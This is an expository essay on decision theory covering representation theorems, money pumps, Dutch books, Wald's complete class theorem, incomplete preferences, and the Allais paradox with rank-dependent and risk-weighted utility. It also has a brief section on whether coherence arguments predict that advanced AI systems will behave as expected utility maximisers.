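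$$V'(A)-V'(B)=\frac{(ad-bc)\,\big(V(A)-V(B)\big)}{\big(cV(A)+d\big)\big(cV(B)+d\big)}.$$

Take good news with a utility of 1 and bad news with a utility of $-1$, each with a probability of 0.5. Exactly one of them is true. If we set $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1$, we get

| | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Bad news | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Either one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

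The ranking hasn't changed, but the good news is now more likely and less good, while the bad news is less likely and worse. The transformation can also reverse which proposition is more likely. If the good news had started with a probability of 0.4, and the bad news with a probability of 0.6 and a utility of $-2/3$, the same four numbers would raise the probability of the good news to 0.6 and lower that of the bad news to 0.4.

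We have less freedom here than in the farmer's two descriptions, where we could multiply the utilities in each state by any positive number. Here the change in a proposition's probability depends only on its utility. Once we have chosen a zero and a unit for utility, we can vary only one more number.

The new probabilities can still be very odd. Suppose the farmer hasn't decided what to plant and gives each crop a probability of one half, whatever the weather. Each combination of crop and weather then has a probability of 0.25. We subtract 5.5 from her original utilities so that they average zero, then apply the transformation with $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.2$ and $d=1$.

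| | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley, wet summer | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.375 |
| Barley, dry summer | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.175 |
| Sunflowers, wet summer | 0.25 | −3.5 | 0.075 |
| Sunflowers, dry summer | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.375 |

She still prefers barley to sunflowers. The utility of barley falls from 0.5 to about 0.45, and that of sunflowers from $-0.5$ to about $-0.56$. But her probability of a wet summer is now about 68% if she plants barley and 17% if she plants sunflowers, so on this description she treats her choice of crop as strong evidence about the weather. Most of us would reject the description for that reason, but it is consistent with her ranking of the propositions.

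The probabilities are unique if utilities have no upper or lower limit. If $c$ were positive, a bad enough proposition would make $cV+d$ negative, and if $c$ were negative, a good enough one would. So $c$ must be zero, which makes $d$ equal to 1 and leaves every probability unchanged. If utilities have a limit in either direction, $c$ can take other values.

It is strange that the uniqueness of someone's beliefs should depend on this. Whether the farmer thinks rain is likely seems unrelated to whether there is a worst possible outcome. Joyce's separate ranking by likelihood avoids this dependence.

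### A different rule for combining the numbers

The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that we can also change the rule that combines the numbers. For example, we could measure belief on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. The employee who gives her team a 0.625 chance of survival would then have a degree of belief of 6.625 that it survives and 4.375 that the company cuts it. The new rule is to subtract 1 from each degree of belief, multiply by the utility of the outcome, and add up the results. Waiting comes to $5.625\times 0.8+3.375\times 0=4.5$, and the sideways move comes to $5.625\times 0.5+3.375\times 0.5=4.5$, so she is still indifferent between them.

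These degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability. The two we worked out add up to 11, more than the 10 that represents certainty. So the theorems show only that we can describe a consistent agent as having probabilities and maximising expected utility, not that her degrees of belief really are probabilities or ought to be.

One reply is that Zynda has only changed the units, since anyone could convert the new numbers back into probabilities, and whatever was more likely before still has the higher number. This is a fair reply to Zynda's example, but it doesn't help with the farmer, because the two descriptions of the farmer differ on whether a wet summer is more likely than a dry one.

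### Is the division a convention?

If preferences are our only evidence, the division between probability and utility is partly a convention. The farmer gives some weight to what happens in wet summers and some to what happens in dry ones. We can treat those weights as her beliefs about how likely each kind of summer is, or as how much she cares about what happens in it. We still can't assign probabilities arbitrarily, because any state that affects her choices needs a probability above zero, and once we fix her utilities in each state, her preferences determine the probabilities.

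Alternatively, people may have beliefs that their choices only partly reveal. This is more plausible if there is other evidence about what they believe. Watching how they respond to new information may not provide that evidence. Suppose the farmer hears a forecast that is three times as likely before a dry summer as before a wet one. Her odds of a wet summer change from 1:1 to 1:3 in the first description, and from 4:1 to 4:3 in the second. If her utilities stay the same, both descriptions still predict the same choices, so we can't tell them apart by watching how she changes her plans.

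Knowing what she learned from helps more. If she has forty years of records in which half the summers were wet, she would naturally give a wet summer a probability of 0.5. On the second description, she expects much more rain than the records suggest, and also happens to care more about dry summers by exactly the amount needed to leave her choices the same. That is possible, but the first description better explains how she came to think as she does.

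We can also ask her what her probabilities are. The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks true probabilities make sense only if we treat them as basic and rely on "unsubstantiated verbal reports" to learn them. Savage distrusted such reports, and people may distort their answers when a lot is at stake. But we can compare what someone says on different occasions and check a forecaster's stated probabilities against what happens.

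A person can answer with a comparison instead of a number, such as that rain is at least as likely as drought. Konek examines accounts that start from such comparative beliefs and use representation theorems to explain numerical degrees of belief. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes measuring beliefs by their relations to each other from measuring them by their role in choice.

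If the farmer sincerely says that a wet summer is no more likely than a dry one, her statement is good evidence for the first description, even though no bet on the weather could distinguish it from the second. The case for a convention is convincing about what choices alone can establish, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what she believes. We can predict which crop she will plant without knowing that fact. Mrs Smith, however, needs to know what her husband believes, and she can't infer this from his bets alone because they also reflect how her death would affect him.

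## What do money pumps, Dutch books and dominance arguments establish?

The representation theorems don't show why anyone should meet their conditions, and Savage defended his conditions partly by citing his own discomfort at violating them. Coherence arguments are meant to give a reason that doesn't depend on feelings, by showing that an agent who violates a condition can be led into a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other available plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

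The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky collected several of these arguments in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He presents them as intuitive reasons to expect that theorems of this kind exist, not as proofs.

### Going round in circles

Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza. She pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She ends up with the slice she started with and one penny less, so she would have done better to refuse every offer.

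The penny can also stand for the time and effort the swaps take. Any of the six possible rankings without ties would keep her from trading in a circle, so the argument doesn't determine which topping she should prefer.

This money pump works only if she doesn't think ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would swap an onion slice for mushroom, so accepting onion means ending up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she pays her penny for the pineapple slice she wants and turns down the onion slice.

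But a different series of offers works even on someone who thinks ahead. Say she starts with onion and knows that a friend will offer her a free swap for pineapple and, if she declines, a free swap for mushroom. She would accept the mushroom, because she prefers it to onion. So when the friend offers pineapple, she is choosing between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take the pineapple. But she likes onion better than pineapple, so she would pay a penny at the start to call off both offers and keep her onion slice, even though she could have kept it for free by declining twice.

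She could escape by resolving to decline both offers and then doing so. But at the last step she would have to turn down mushroom even though she prefers it to the slice in her hand. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can carry out such a resolution.

### Consistent prices for lives and fruit

Yudkowsky's next example comes from an experiment published in 2000. Psychologists told people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most people were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But spending on the hospital's other needs can save lives too. Suppose a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, and the hospital could use ten more machines. If Robert pays for the transplant instead, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30.

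Say that Robert has $100 million, doesn't care about money for its own sake, and wants to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, we can find a price per life, perhaps $500,000, such that he funded the options that cost less and rejected those that cost more. If there were no such price, he could save more lives by moving money from an expensive option to a cheaper one.

Large options complicate this a little. With $4 million left, Robert can't spend $5 million to save 15 lives, so he might spend his $4 million on saving eight, at a higher price per life.

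Robert need not have a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. The price also depends on his budget. With twice the money he would fund more expensive options, although he would care about each life as much as before.

Robert may not value all lives equally. He might save one ten-year-old rather than five seventy-year-olds, in which case he is no longer trying to save the most people. Yudkowsky uses an example about fruit to show what consistency still requires.

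Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she hadn't traded. She bought oranges for 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, so no single exchange rate can explain her trades. Similarly, if Robert uses different exchange rates between children and grandparents in two wards, he could move money between the wards to save more people of one age group and no fewer of the other.

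If Alice's exchange rates are consistent, we can express them in a common unit, with an apple worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Yudkowsky presents this as one route to the idea of utility. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, this one covers only trades between known quantities, so we can't infer from it whether Alice would give up one orange for an even chance of three.

### Betting prices that guarantee a loss

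Dutch books apply the same idea to uncertainty. Suppose a market-maker sets a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, and will buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. She sets $0.60 for heads and $0.70 for tails on the same coin toss. A customer sells her one of each for $1.30. Exactly one ticket wins, so he pays her $1 and keeps $0.30 however the coin lands. If her prices had added up to less than $1, he could have made a sure profit by buying both tickets instead.

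We can leave out the market-maker. Suppose Alice multiplies utilities by 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails, and we offer her 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. By her calculation the offer is worth

$$0.6\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.8=1.04$$

apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If her numbers for all the possible results added up to only 0.9, she would value a certain 1.1 apples at 0.99 and refuse to give up one apple for them.

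Someone who breaks the rule for conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another happens, is also open to a Dutch book. Suppose the market-maker sets prices for three kinds of ticket, each of which pays $1 if it wins. The first costs $0.60 and wins if it rains tomorrow. The second costs $0.70 and wins if the organisers call off a match, but if it doesn't rain, the bet is cancelled and the price refunded. The third costs $0.20 and wins if it rains and they call off the match. A customer sells her ten tickets of each of the first two kinds and buys ten of the third.

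| The customer's gain | No rain | Rain, match played | Rain, match called off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells ten tickets on rain | $6 | −$4 | −$4 |
| Sells ten tickets on a cancelled match, given rain | $0 | $7 | −$3 |
| Buys ten tickets on both | −$2 | −$2 | $8 |
| Total | $4 | $1 | $1 |

The price for both events should have been $0.6\times 0.7=0.42$ dollars. Suppose someone buys seven tenths of a ticket on rain for $0.42. If it rains, she gets $0.70, which is exactly the price of one ticket on the match being cancelled. Her $0.42 therefore gets her $1 if both events happen and nothing otherwise, the same payoff as the third ticket.

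People seldom buy and sell bets at the same price, and for good reason. A stranger who is eager to bet may know something they don't, and losing a dollar can matter more than winning one. Yudkowsky accepts this and treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that people prefer more apples to fewer.

Even when a person's prices obey the laws of probability, they might not match his beliefs. Mr Smith would value a ticket that pays £1 if his wife's operation succeeds at two thirds of a pound, and one that pays £1 if it fails at one third. The prices add up to £1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him, although he believes the two results are equally likely.

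### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. He admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration, but a picture with two states shows the main idea.

Suppose a shopkeeper has to order her stock before she knows whether the summer will be wet or dry. The payoffs are in utility.

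| Plan | Wet summer | Dry summer | Best when the weight on a wet summer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only umbrellas | 10 | 0 | at least 0.7 |
| Only sunhats | 0 | 10 | at most 0.3 |
| Some of each | 7 | 7 | from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Rent out the shop | 4 | 4 | never |

Renting out the shop is dominated, because stocking some of each does better in either summer. The other three plans are not dominated. If we put a weight of $w$ on a wet summer and $1-w$ on a dry one, their weighted payoffs are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 7. Each is best for some value of $w$, so a shopkeeper who picks an undominated plan acts as if she were maximising expected utility with that value of $w$ as her probability of a wet summer.

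To see why this works in general, we can plot each plan as a point, with its payoff in a wet summer on one axis and in a dry summer on the other. She can also toss a coin to choose between plans, which adds all the points on the lines between them and inside the shape they enclose. The undominated points lie along the upper right edge. We can draw a straight line through any of them with no available point beyond it, and its slope gives the ratio of the weights.

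The theorem depends on the coin toss. If she can't stock some of each, no single plan dominates renting, because neither umbrellas nor sunhats alone does better than renting in both summers. But renting isn't best for any weights, because at least one of the other two plans always has a weighted payoff of 5 or more. The theorem still holds because choosing between them by a fair coin toss has an expected payoff of 5 in either summer, which dominates renting.

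The theorem also covers people who learn something before they act. If the shopkeeper will hear a forecast first, her plan is a rule such as "umbrellas if the forecast is wet, sunhats if it is dry". According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an article on a website that explained mathematics and AI, anyone who follows an undominated rule can be viewed as starting with a prior (probabilities held before seeing the evidence), updating it on what they observe and choosing accordingly.

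All this takes the utilities as given. Without them, we couldn't say that the coin toss is worth 5 in each summer or compare that with the 4 from renting. The weights also need not be the shopkeeper's beliefs, because her choices, like the farmer's, fix only the product of probability and utility.

### Is there a theorem for the whole conclusion?

People often combine these results into the claim that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems cited for this claim establishes it.

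| Result | What it starts from | What it concludes | Does it involve dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | preferences that meet listed conditions | the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility | no |
| Dutch book arguments | betting prices | prices that violate the laws of probability allow a sure loss | yes, but only for prices |
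| Cox's theorem | degrees of belief that meet listed conditions | they can be converted into probabilities | no |
| Complete class theorem | utilities for every outcome | an undominated plan maximises expected utility for some prior | yes, but it takes the utilities as given |

Thornley's critics replied that "coherence theorem" had always been a loose label, and that every theorem has assumptions. They also pointed out that we can prove smaller results about exploitation. For example, suppose an agent names the price she would pay for every possible swap. If the prices around some circle of swaps add up to more than zero, someone can pump her for money. But an agent who can name all these prices already has complete preferences, and Thornley thinks the arguments fail to support completeness.

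### An agent with incomplete preferences

In Thornley's example, someone can't say whether she would rather have a Fabergé egg ($A$) or her long-lost wedding album ($B$). She prefers the egg with a dollar added ($A^+$) to the egg alone, but still has no preference between $A^+$ and $B$. Like the employee who couldn't settle on a figure for her present job, she has incomplete preferences rather than being indifferent.

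Suppose she has $A^+$, and a dealer offers her the album for it. She has no preference, so she may accept. The dealer then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with $A$ when she could have kept $A^+$. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

However, her preferences permit these trades but don't require them. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up $A^+$ for the album, so she now refuses $A$ and keeps the album. This leaves her no worse off by her own standards, since she has no preference between the two.

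The rule can't force her to act against her preferences later if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming. Suppose she has turned down $X$, so the rule forbids $Y$, which is worse than $X$. Suppose also that this leaves her with only $Z$, which is worse than $Y$. By transitivity, $Z$ is also worse than $X$. Everything she could still get would then be worse than $X$, so she wouldn't have turned $X$ down if she had thought ahead.

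The woman with circular tastes in pizza could also protect herself by sticking to a plan, but she would have to refuse a slice she preferred, which the woman with the album never has to do. Her rule does make her choices depend on the past, since she could choose either the album or the egg if she hadn't already given up the egg with the dollar. This isn't a serious objection, because a rational choice can depend on more than what is still available. Someone who has no preference between two options can reasonably let her earlier choices decide between them.

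The philosopher Johan Gustafsson takes the other side in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), arguing that compelling money pumps show that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and a version of independence. But the money pump for completeness works only if the agent doesn't follow a rule like Thornley's. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so a successful defence of incomplete preferences would weaken those arguments too.

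Gustafsson makes a weaker case for continuity. Bales (2023) explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* why it falls short of a money pump. The employee who dreads dismissal above all else would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of it, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. Each penny buys her something she wants, so she hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though the price may seem excessive.

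### Missed gains

An agent can avoid losses and still miss opportunities. The AI researcher John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, but later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit in advance to more complete ones.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one.

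| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of those. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by agreeing in advance to give up their vetoes.

Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone will offer them anchovy if they have mushroom, and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, which gives David an expected utility of 2 and John 1.5. With the agreement, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which gives David 2.5 and John 2.

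The agreement might need adjusting if the starting chances are different. If John and David have an 80% chance of starting with anchovy, giving up both vetoes would lower David's expected utility from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one quarter, they still end up with anchovy 80% of the time, but the other 20% is pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

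Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that their argument is fully rigorous. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely and how to share the gains. The basic version also ignores that someone might accept a worse pizza now to swap it for a better one later.

The argument is most convincing for committees whose members have vetoes. A single person with incomplete preferences doesn't have to behave like such a committee. She can accept anchovy in place of mushroom without preferring it, and accept pepperoni in place of anchovy, as long as she never takes something worse than what she has turned down. In the example with equal starting chances, she would get the same pizzas as John and David do under their agreement, without having to complete her preferences.

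### Does any behaviour maximise some utility function?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in 2018. If we are free to choose the utility function, we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. In Bales's version, someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Her preferences seem circular, but she may prefer a banana to an apple at the first swap, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. We could also assign a utility of 1 to her exact course of action and 0 to everything else.

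On this description she has lost nothing by going round the circle, because she paid three pennies for something she wanted. We can therefore use a coherence argument to fault her only if we have first settled what counts as an outcome. She has followed a dominated strategy if she cares only about which fruit she ends up with and how much money she has left, but if she enjoys swapping fruit, she may have spent her pennies well.

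Defenders of coherence arguments can accept this and say that the arguments are about agents who care about some specified range of outcomes, and that the conclusion isn't trivial for those agents. Bales adds that we have to constrain the probabilities too, since otherwise we could choose them to fit whatever the agent does.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but responds that when it is useful to model an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent will also seem to pursue goals. Such a model is useful when it predicts many choices from a few numbers. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but ten utilities are enough to predict the choice in every pair and in every lottery over those outcomes. A utility function that just lists someone's past choices is as long as the record of those choices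 and doesn't predict what she will do next.

### Predictions about AI

Some researchers have used coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Arbital predicts that if the process that makes an AI very capable also removes all the self-defeating behaviour that humans can detect, the AI will probably look to us as if it has consistent utilities and beliefs. Bales rejects a stronger argument, which concludes that AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans will act as expected utility maximisers because they will avoid exploitation. He points out that company boards survive in competitive markets even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. Being exploitable does no harm if nobody takes advantage, and satisfying all the coherence conditions takes computing power that a system could use for something else. He thinks the most we can expect is some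 pressure towards approximating expected utility maximisation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that a system will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, has enough to lose from it, and is motivated and able to change its preferences. Training could also supply the pressure from outside, because scoring systems on their results penalises those that waste resources by acting on circular preferences.

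Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this kind of consistency in 2025. They asked models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes, then checked how well a single utility function fitted each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models, which also came closer to valuing lotteries at the average utility of their outcomes. Shah's objection doesn't apply to this result, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and the fit could have been poor. But the models had to pick one option from each pair, which makes it hard to tell indifference from having no preference. Answering hypothetical questions consistently is also weaker evidence than acting consistently when there is something to lose.

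## Must a rational agent weight outcomes by their probabilities and nothing else?

Expected utility theory lets an agent give outcomes any utilities she likes, but it requires her to weight those utilities by the outcomes' probabilities. The economist Maurice Allais thought this was too strict. In 1953 he described pairs of choices that many sensible people make and that no utilities can explain. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a simplified version of these choices, in which anyone who doesn't win gets nothing.

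| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Yudkowsky reports that most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 45% chance in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

$$u(1\text{m})>0.9\,u(5\text{m}).$$

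The second choice requires $0.5\,u(1\text{m})<0.45\,u(5\text{m})$. Dividing by 0.5 gives

$$u(1\text{m})<0.9\,u(5\text{m}),$$

which contradicts the first requirement. Diminishing utility of money can't help, because the argument works however much or little the extra $4 million is worth. Expected utility theory says to take the riskier option both times if the extra $4 million would improve her life by more than one ninth as much as the first million, and the safer option both times if it would improve it by less.

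The second choice adds a coin toss to the first. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she gets the option she picked. Independence implies that the toss shouldn't affect her preference, but it does for someone who makes the Allais choices.

### How common is the pattern?

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published some for a similar problem in 1979. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recount that 80% of subjects chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. At least 45% of the subjects must have made both choices. The exact share is unknown because the raw data no longer exist.

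Researchers call this the common-ratio effect because the second problem multiplies both chances by the same number. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations. They found the effect in 59.4% of the designs, no effect in 30.1%, and the reverse effect in 10.5%. The common-ratio effect appeared more often when the second problem had much smaller chances than the first, and when the two prizes were close in size. Larger prizes made it more frequent if they were hypothetical, but less frequent if people could win them.

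Allais's more famous problem has two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The second choice differs from the first only in that the 89% chance of $1 million shared by both options becomes an 89% chance of nothing. Many people choose the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, which again violates independence. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, call this finding fragile. It appeared in 46.9% of 81 designs, and the reverse appeared in 19.8%.

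Some of the common-ratio effect may be due to careless choices. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the safer option in both problems, as expected utility theory allows, but sometimes picks the wrong one. The second problem halves the chances, which halves the difference in expected utility between the options, so she will probably make more mistakes there. If she picks the safer option 80% of the time in the first problem and 60% in the second, she will show the Allais pattern (safer first, then riskier) $0.8\times 0.4=32\%$ of the time and the reverse $0.2\times 0.6=12\%$ of the time.

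McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) by asking 900 people for valuations. In our example, they would ask what certain sum is as good as a 90% chance of $5 million, and then what sum would make a 50% chance of receiving it as good as a 45% chance of $5 million. Expected utility theory requires the same answer to both questions. They found no evidence of a systematic preference of the kind Allais described.

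Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that errors can distort valuations too. They prefer to count a design as showing the effect only if most people choose the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. Random errors make a preference look weaker, but they don't normally make someone choose against it more than half the time. By this stricter test, they find the effect in 41% of the 143 designs and the reverse in 7%. In the 2024 experiments, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of designs.

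Their test can still mislead when people's preferences differ. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both problems but mistakenly pick the riskier one half the time in the second, while everyone else always picks the riskier one. Two thirds then choose the safer option in the first problem and one third in the second, even though everyone's preferences fit expected utility theory. But if we allow for errors like these, hardly any data can count against the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated people whose preferences violated the theory. The majority test detected the violation in 9,727 of 10,000 simulations, and the more lenient standard detected it in 3.

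The results also depend on which gambles experimenters choose. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. Near the classic values, they found both of Allais's effects. Across much of the rest of the range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect, from his more famous problem, was reversed. This pattern is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory and with its main rivals, most of which predict both effects everywhere.

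The economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2024 that many apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes in a difficult calculation. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes containing $25 each and 10 empty ones. In the risky version, they get the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, they always get the average of all the boxes, here $22.50. People misjudged the riskless sets in much the same way as the risky ones. Critics who reanalysed the data replied that many subjects had misunderstood the riskless version, and that the similarity largely disappears among those who answered the comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt. It is still unclear how much of the behaviour is due to confusion.

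Even if most people make the Allais choices by mistake, someone could make them deliberately. Savage made them when he first saw a problem of this kind, but decided on reflection that he had been wrong. Allais thought that a reasonable person could reflect and still stand by them.

### Decision weights

The economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1987 how to represent caution without a curved utility function. In his "dual theory", each extra dollar is worth the same, but the agent adjusts the probabilities. A chance $p$ of winning $x$ dollars is worth $w(p)\,x$, where $w(p)$ is a decision weight that can differ from $p$. This suits someone like Ann, who values every dollar equally but is cautious about gambles.

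Yaari's theory can fit the Allais choices, but only with extreme weights. For someone to prefer a sure million to a 90% chance of five million, $w(0.9)$ must be below 0.2. The same person would then take a sure dollar over a 90% chance of five dollars, which few people would do.

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, allows both curved utility and decision weights. List the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$. The value of the gamble is

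$$V=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n}w\big(P(\text{at least }x_i)\big)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight $w(p)$, where $p$ is her chance of doing at least as well as the better outcome. The weight is 0 when $p=0$ and 1 when $p=1$, and it never falls as $p$ rises. If $w(p)=p$, the result is expected utility.

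The ranking matters because adjusting each outcome's probability separately can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42 and utility equals money. A coin toss between $100 and $101 would then be worth $0.42\times 100+0.42\times 101=84.42$, less than a certain $100, even though the toss always pays at least $100. The rank-dependent formula gives $100+0.42\times 1=100.42$.

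We can now fit the Allais choices by giving $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.25, and by weighting chances of 90%, 50% and 45% at 0.7, 0.42 and 0.39.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1\times 1=1$ | $0.7\times 1.25=0.875$ |
| Second choice | $0.42\times 1=0.42$ | $0.39\times 1.25=0.4875$ |

The agent takes the safer option in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Going from certainty to a 90% chance lowers the weight by 0.3, but going from 50% to 45% lowers it by only 0.03.

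Not every way of underweighting probabilities works. If we square them, the weight for 45% is 81% of the weight for 50%, and the weight for 90% is also 81% of the weight for certainty, so the agent must choose the same way in both cases, whatever the utilities. Squaring does fit Allais's more famous problem with the same utilities. In the first choice, the gamble is worth $0.99^2\times 1+0.1^2\times 0.25\approx 0.983$, less than the certain million. In the second, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.0125, more than the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.0121.

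A decision weight describes how much a chance matters in an agent's choice, not how likely she thinks it is. An agent who gives a 90% chance of winning a weight of 0.7 still expects to win nine times in ten. The weight also depends on what else could happen. Her 10% chance of getting nothing has a weight of 0.3 because it is her chance of the worst outcome. If the same 10% chance were her only chance of a prize, its weight might be just 0.1.

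### Can such weights be rational?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent can weight outcomes by more than their probabilities. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she holds that what an agent should choose depends on three things: how much the agent wants each outcome, how likely it is, and how much weight the agent gives to the worse possibilities compared with the better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this weighting to dividing goods fairly among the agent's possible future selves, where the agent may give priority to those who would do badly.

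Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, applies the rank-dependent formula to the agent's own degrees of belief. Its representation theorem derives unique probabilities, unique decision weights, and utilities up to a positive affine transformation from the agent's preferences. The theory replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker requirement, that a shared outcome make no difference when the acts rank the states from worst to best in the same order. That order can change in the Allais problem, so the weaker requirement need not apply there.

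A cautious person in Buchak's sense has a convex weighting function, so each extra percentage point of probability adds at least as much weight as the last. The weights of 0.7, 0.42 and 0.39 aren't convex, since the first 45 points add 0.39 and the next 45 add only 0.31. But a convex function can also fit the choices. If $w(p)=0.8p$ up to a 90% chance and then rises steeply to 1, the weights are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.36. The options are then worth 1 and 0.9 in the first choice, and 0.40 and 0.45 in the second.

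This view is attractive partly because it represents caution separately from the declining value of extra goods. Expected utility theory has to represent both in the utility function, as with Ann and Beth.

Decision weights also avoid a strange result that the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however wealthy she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Suppose instead that she values every dollar equally and gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.47. The small gamble is worth $-100+0.47\times 210=-1.3$, so she refuses it, but she would risk $1,000 for a gain of $1,128.

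### Paying to move a switch

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who makes the Allais choices can end up with a dominated strategy. Suppose a switch is set to A, which gives $1 million for certain. It can also be set to B, which gives a 90% chance of $5 million. In a minute, someone will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails she gets whatever the switch is set to.

Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million. Moving the switch to B would give her a 45% chance of $5 million, which she prefers, so she pays a penny to move it. The coin lands tails. She now has a 90% chance of $5 million but would rather have the million for certain, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her two pennies on tails and one on heads.

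She can avoid this loss by thinking ahead. If she knows that she would move the switch back after tails, she won't pay to move it in the first place. But she still wants the 45% chance of $5 million, so she would pay an extra penny to lock the switch at B before the toss. That strategy is dominated too, because she could have moved the switch and left it there without paying for the lock. She would also rather set the switch before the toss than wait to see the coin, even though waiting would give her free information.

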